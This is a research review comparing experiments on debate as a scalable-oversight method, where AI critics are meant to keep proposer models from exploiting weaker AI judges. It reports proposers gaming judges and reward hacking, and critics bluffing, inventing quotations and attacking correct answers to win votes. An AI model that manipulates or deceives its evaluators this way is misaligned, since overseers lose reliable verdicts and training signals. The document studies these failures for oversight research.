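Adding a critic makes the proposer submit the right program instead of the wrong one, whether the procedure averages over the criticisms or uses the most damaging one. The judge only has to score the right program higher than the wrong one, not reject the wrong one outright.

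The full tree takes about 52,500 calls to the debater model and costs around $500 per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which helps explain why the experiment was so small.

### What selection did on three kinds of task

The questions came from LiveCodeBench, ARC-AGI-1 and miniF2F, a set of theorems to prove in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Arcadia Alignment kept only questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got right in more than 5% and at most 60% of attempts, so that selection could help. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered in one word without reasoning first.

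| Task | Selecting answers by the judge alone | Adding a critic | Adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Accuracy fell while approval rose | Accuracy improved | Improved further |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Accuracy rose by about 20 points | Improved | Improved further |
| Lean | Signs of exploitation | Accuracy improved | Accuracy fell |

On LiveCodeBench, stronger selection made the answers more convincing to the judge but less often correct, a pattern that a one-off test would miss. Adding a critic reversed this pattern.

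The critic might have helped only because it added computation. To check, the group gave the proposer extra thinking about as long as a full debate. Debate still did better on the programs and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on Lean. The group suggests that Lean proofs depend more on long chains of reasoning. They may also be hard to settle by argument. If a critic objects that a lemma doesn't exist in Lean's library and the proposer insists that it does, a judge that can't run Lean has to rely on memory. This would fit the finding that rebuttals raised the proposer's win rate on Lean while lowering its accuracy.

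Choosing the most damaging criticisms made almost no difference on programs or Lean proofs, just as on the puzzles. This could mean that developers don't need to train the critic, which would remove much of the reason for adversarial training.

The null result is weaker than it seems because the comparison condition used the average score over the whole pool, rather than the score from a single criticism, which already smooths out much of the judge's noise. In a follow-up, a member of the group separated the effect of averaging over criticisms from that of choosing the worst one. Averaging helped a lot, while choosing the worst criticism helped noticeably only on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. The estimates also get noisier as selection concentrates on a few criticisms, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

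### When the critic can't produce a counterexample

Selecting better criticisms helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench programming questions, which the averages don't show. On those five, the better criticisms usually contained a worked numerical counterexample.

One question requires a program that computes the average number of moves a random walk needs to visit every point on a tree. The tree has N arms, each M steps long, and the walk starts at the centre. The proposer had guessed a formula, N × M × (N × M + N − 1), from the one example in the question. In a weak criticism, the critic tried several small cases and calculated an average of 6 moves for two arms of length one. This matched the formula, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a strong criticism, the critic calculated 4 moves for the same case and pointed out that the formula gives 6, which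 reduced the judge's score to zero.

Neither criticism gave the right answer, which is 5. The first move always reaches the end of one arm. From there, every two moves give an even chance of reaching the other end, which takes four more moves on average. The strong criticism included an input on which the program does fail, but miscalculated the right answer for it. The judge reached the right verdict without noticing the error, so in this case selection rewarded a confident contradiction as much as it would have rewarded a correct argument.

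In another question, the program had to find the cheapest mix of two types of machine. It used a search method that works only if costs fall steadily to a minimum and then rise. The critic pointed out that rounding could break this pattern, but it got some of the costs wrong, and the program handled both of its test cases correctly. The critic then claimed that a counterexample must exist, without giving one. Selecting stronger criticisms lowered proposer accuracy on this question because even the best of ten criticisms contained no working counterexample.

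On the machine question, the critic understood in general what was wrong, but the question was too hard for it to give a criticism that helped the judge, as happens with obfuscated arguments. This was partly because Arcadia Alignment had turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, so the critic had to search for flaws in public. It often announced and withdrew several flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust it.

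Selection also can't show what a model would learn across thousands of questions, so a protocol that passes the best-of-N test may still fail in training. Selection only picks among answers the model already writes, whereas training can make a rare habit universal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a proposer trained without a critic showed one manipulative habit in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. Exploiting the judge also seemed to carry over to new questions more easily than mathematical skill did, perhaps because a judge has the same weaknesses whatever the question.

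### Better answers and a worse judge on MATH

Researchers in another 2026 project, which *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses as concurrent work, trained debaters on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers compared training on the true answers, training on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and two forms of debate. In the shorter form, the critic replied once to the proposer's solution. The longer form added a response from the proposer and a final reply from the critic.

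Proposer accuracy rose in all four runs. As the researchers had predicted, both forms of debate ended with accuracy between that of the run without a critic and that of the run with true answers. When Qwen3-30B also served as the judge, the four runs were no longer clearly separated. That judge could already classify answers almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could add almost nothing.

But with the weaker judge, the verdicts in the longer debates got much worse after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to attack every solution harshly and emphatically, whether or not it contained a mistake. Sometimes it first agreed with the solution and turned against it only in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger judge also began to reject more correct solutions, but the change was slower.

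The proposer kept improving because training uses the verdicts to compare its solutions with each other. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and training compares each one's reward with the group's average. If hostile critiques lower every reward by the same amount, the comparison doesn't change.

Suppose the judge approves 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and 85% of answers are right. Its verdicts are correct only 31% of the time, whereas approving everything would be correct 85% of the time. But a right answer still receives four times as much reward as a wrong one on average, so training still pushes the proposer towards right answers. Youden's J, the approval rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, is 0.15, which is poor but above zero. The arguments can therefore mislead the judge about any one answer while the rewards remain informative in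 training.

This is only slightly reassuring, because a smaller difference in reward is harder to distinguish from noise, and developers couldn't use such verdicts to decide whether to accept an answer. If the critic eventually got the judge to reject everything, the rewards would carry no information.

The results are also preliminary. The published comparison used one random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the run without a critic. They did not test an untrained critic, so they couldn't tell whether training the critic contributed anything.

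### Training on mathematics with room to improve

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from August 2026, reports a larger experiment with stronger models and harder problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which means training on a model's verdicts. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both proposer and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed and which solved about 67% of the problems on its own. The debater model started with a slightly lower solve rate than the judge but soon passed it.

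The judge voted eight times on each answer. If six votes favoured the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used true answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

Without a critic, the proposer's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge also became more careless, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy was two points higher with debate, which closed 45% of the gap to training on true answers.

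The difference in accuracy after the peak matters more than the two-point difference at the peak, because developers who lack true answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and so can't stop training at the best moment. Comparing the published peaks favors the method without a critic, because its best stopping point was identified with hindsight.

Several limitations make the size of debate's advantage uncertain. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent. They pooled only three runs without a critic and four with one. Debate also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Slower learning may therefore explain some of the delay in exploitation, although it less obviously explains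 the higher peak.

Changing what the judge saw wasn't enough to produce the effect. When the judge compared two solutions side by side without a critic, the proposer exploited the judge faster than before. Asking for solutions in short numbered steps also made the problem worse.

The researchers then prompted the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overcame this instruction, and the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy as before, with or without a critic. With a weakened judge, accuracy also recovered when the critic was told to mislead. This is a mild test, because a model following a prompt to be wrong may be much easier to correct than one that has learned to deceive.

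### When a rebuttal helps

Rebuttals rarely changed verdicts in the one-off debates that Elasky and colleagues ran. The Google DeepMind experiment suggests that in training, their value depends on the judge. With the normal judge, letting the proposer answer the critic did not help. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. Exploitation became faster, and the three formats now differed clearly. Debate with a rebuttal worked best, followed by debate without one, and training without a critic worked worst. With the rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been under the normal judge.

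When arguing to the weakened judge, the critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. The proposer responded with accusations and heavy emphasis. Still, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had read both sides. This may be because a rebuttal exposes invented quotations, which are much easier to check than the mathematics.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

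In early trials, criticisms had no length limit. They grew longer, their length swayed the judge, and the critic soon won on almost every question. Proposer accuracy then collapsed. The researchers solved this by penalising criticisms that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, but they did not limit the critic's private reasoning. Training was similar under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

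They conclude that debate training with current models will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Part of the problem is that the critic moves second, so it can adapt its attack to the proposer's solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will stand up to any criticism.

A word limit that protects the judge from padding could also prevent the critic from making a valid point. A counterexample to a program may fit in one sentence, but explaining a subtle mistake in a long proof may take several pages. Nobody has shown that 150 words would be enough on much harder tasks.

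Even with the limit, the critic rarely conceded by late in training, although its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. It had often done so early on, but it earned whatever share of the votes the proposer lost, so it never gained by agreeing. It behaved the same way under a prompt that asked for the strongest case against the solution. The judge therefore learned almost nothing from the fact that the critic objected, but some of the objections were good. The critic often pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, although it also complained about trivial ambiguities in the question.

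The researchers also trained the critic with access to the true labels while keeping the proposer fixed. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for accuracy, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Its ability to recognise a bad solution was therefore not the main obstacle. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from.

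The rules may have made the judge's task harder than necessary. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, rather than whether the reasoning was sound. Even if the critic exposed a faulty step, the answer might still be correct, and the judge would have to solve the problem again to find out.

### What could explain the different results?

| | Arcadia Alignment | MATH experiment | *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* |
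|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Best-of-N selection | Training, one published seed | Training, several runs |
| Room for the proposer to improve | Large, by choice of questions | Small before the length limit | Moderate |
| Main judge | Mid-sized, one-word verdicts | Much smaller than the debaters | Somewhat weaker, with reasoning |
| Limit on the critic | One to three paragraphs | 768 tokens per turn | 50 to 150 words |
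| Judge with a critic | Harder to exploit on programs and Lean | Increasingly rejected right answers | Stable for much longer |
| Effect of training or selecting the critic | None detected | Not isolated | Untrained critics no better than none |

Google DeepMind's researchers attribute the contrast with the MATH experiment partly to difficulty. Qwen3-30B had largely saturated MATH before training began, and they think this is why the other team limited it to 768 tokens of reasoning, which made it artificially weak. Saturation also limits what the critic can learn from finding mistakes. If the proposer is right 95% of the time, an honest critic can win at most 5% of debates, and almost every further win has to come from persuading the judge to reject a right answer. A proposer that is right 70% of the time gives the critic six times as many mistakes to find.

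Judge strength and the word limit are at least as plausible explanations. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was much weaker than the debaters, and harsh language swayed it easily. The MATH critic could also write several times as much as a critic with a 100-word limit. Having the last word can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in Google DeepMind's main format.

The two teams that examined the critic's training seem to disagree. Arcadia Alignment found that a prompted critic was enough, while Google DeepMind's preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes worse. The amount of pressure on the proposer could explain the difference. Choosing the best of ten answers gives the proposer few opportunities to learn how a fixed critic behaves, but over a long training run it may learn which mistakes that critic always misses. Arcadia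 also averaged over 50 criticisms, which probably made its fixed critic much more reliable than a single response from a frozen model.

The results for rebuttals are less consistent. Google DeepMind found them useful only when the judge was weak, which matches Arcadia's gains with a judge that couldn't reason before answering. But rebuttals still helped when Arcadia let its judge reason about the LiveCodeBench programs, so the type of task may matter as well as the judge's strength. No team has yet varied difficulty while keeping the models, the judge and the word limit the same, so all these explanations are untested.

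Earlier training experiments don't settle whether arguments stay informative when debaters are trained to win. The gains in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* came from debates about a hidden story, where better quotations could help. Guan and Hou reported a failure, but their prover barely changed during training. A standard measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point stayed almost flat. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters didn't show clear learning either, so their experiment can't show how well-trained debaters would affect a judge.

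### Training on open-ended tasks

Several newer projects train models with criticism on open-ended work, though each of them makes the judge's job easier in some way.

In *RLAC* (2025), a model writes short biographies, and a trained critic picks out a claim as likely to be wrong. An external program then checks that claim against Wikipedia. Training this way made the biographies more accurate than competing methods did, with far fewer checks. Training against a fixed reward model made the text longer but not consistently more accurate. The experiment supports the idea that a critic can reduce the checking needed by identifying likely errors. But the program had access to a reliable source, so it didn't have to rely on the critic's arguments.

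In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas. A panel of larger models, given the abstract of a published paper, discussed whether each idea matched the paper's method. In a test on 177 examples labelled by seven experts, 85% of the ideas that a single model approved were real matches. A panel of two analysts and a final evaluator made no false approvals, but it approved only 30% of the real matches. This may be a good tradeoff for training, because a model learns to exploit false approvals.

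Experts then rated ideas for 30 unsolved research questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The trained model scored higher than the original for novelty (3.43 vs. 2.83) and effectiveness (3.38 vs. 2.93), but slightly lower for feasibility. However, it had chosen its best idea out of ten. The main comparisons also don't include a model trained on the single judge's verdicts, so the discussion may have contributed little to the gain. And the panel members were frozen models comparing an idea with a known answer, rather than trained opponents arguing about an unknown one.

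Other projects have moved away from opposing debaters. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains critics for writing tasks and rewards a critic when it identifies a real weakness, the writer acts on its advice, and the text improves as intended. The critic therefore gains nothing from attacking good work. But the reward still depends on a judge's opinion of what counts as a weakness or an improvement, so the writer and critic could learn together to please that judge.

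Two more results come closer to debate, although neither involves open-ended work. In *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning*, Ranaldi and Ranaldi (2026) used a weaker model's verdicts on debates to fine-tune the stronger models that had argued. Those models defended only answers they believed. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, developers have also used a debate-like method in large-scale mathematical training. One model criticises a proof and another criticises that criticism, which gives the first critic an incentive to avoid false objections that was missing from the MATH experiment.

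Google DeepMind's researchers want to extend debate training to tasks without clear answers. To estimate accuracy there, they suggest treating the verdicts of a more powerful judge, which takes no part in training, as correct. This would reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge. It would miss tricks that fool both judges, and without known answers, nobody could measure how common those are.
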